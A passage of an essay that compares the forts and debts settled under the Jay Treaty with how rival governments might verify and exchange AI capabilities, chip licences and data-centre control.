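| Deposits with a third party | Yes | Nobody, if the depositor earns the interest | Only if the deposits keep growing |
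| Chips that need licences | Within one licence period | A rival, if its own chips keep running | Yes, unless unlicensed chips replace them |

Licensed chips come closest to a good security between rivals, but no version exists yet that either government would trust. Until one does, rivals would have to rely on things they can already withhold, such as trade and chip deliveries, and accept that the other side may doubt their willingness to resume them.

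### How far the forts resemble AI

An AI capability is harder to observe than a fort. American officers could walk around Detroit and confirm that the British had gone, but an AI developer can keep its best model private, and tests of its public products would not reveal it.

The value of a fort also changed slowly. Detroit controlled the same stretch of water in 1796 as in 1783, so the exchange still made sense after thirteen years of delay. A private model might surpass everything its rivals have within a few months. The two governments took about three years to repair their bargain after the American commissioners walked out in 1799, and a country that fell behind in AI might not be able to wait that long.

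A fort could also change hands, so Britain no longer had Detroit once American troops took it over. A developer that gives a model to a rival can keep a copy, and one that promises to delete a model would struggle to prove that no copy remained. Its engineers would also remember how they built it. Nobody can hand back an AI capability the way Britain handed back a fort, so it can't serve as the same kind of security.

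But the Jay Treaty also dealt with debts, which were hidden and hard to value. In 1794 neither government knew how much Americans owed or which debtors could have paid. An AI capability is much more like the debts than the forts in these respects, and Britain and the United States still included the debts in an exchange.

Britain and the United States eventually gave up on calculating exactly what the merchants had lost and agreed on a fixed sum of £600,000, which Britain could count. The sum was a crude measure of the losses. A limit on chips or training compute is a similarly crude measure of what a country's AI can do, but the other side can check it.

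A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is a modern counterpart to the forts. It is hard to hide and stays where it is. Its owner can switch it off while foreign inspectors watch, and switch it on again if the agreement fails. Two governments could therefore exchange control over such buildings in steps, but not what the computers inside had already produced.
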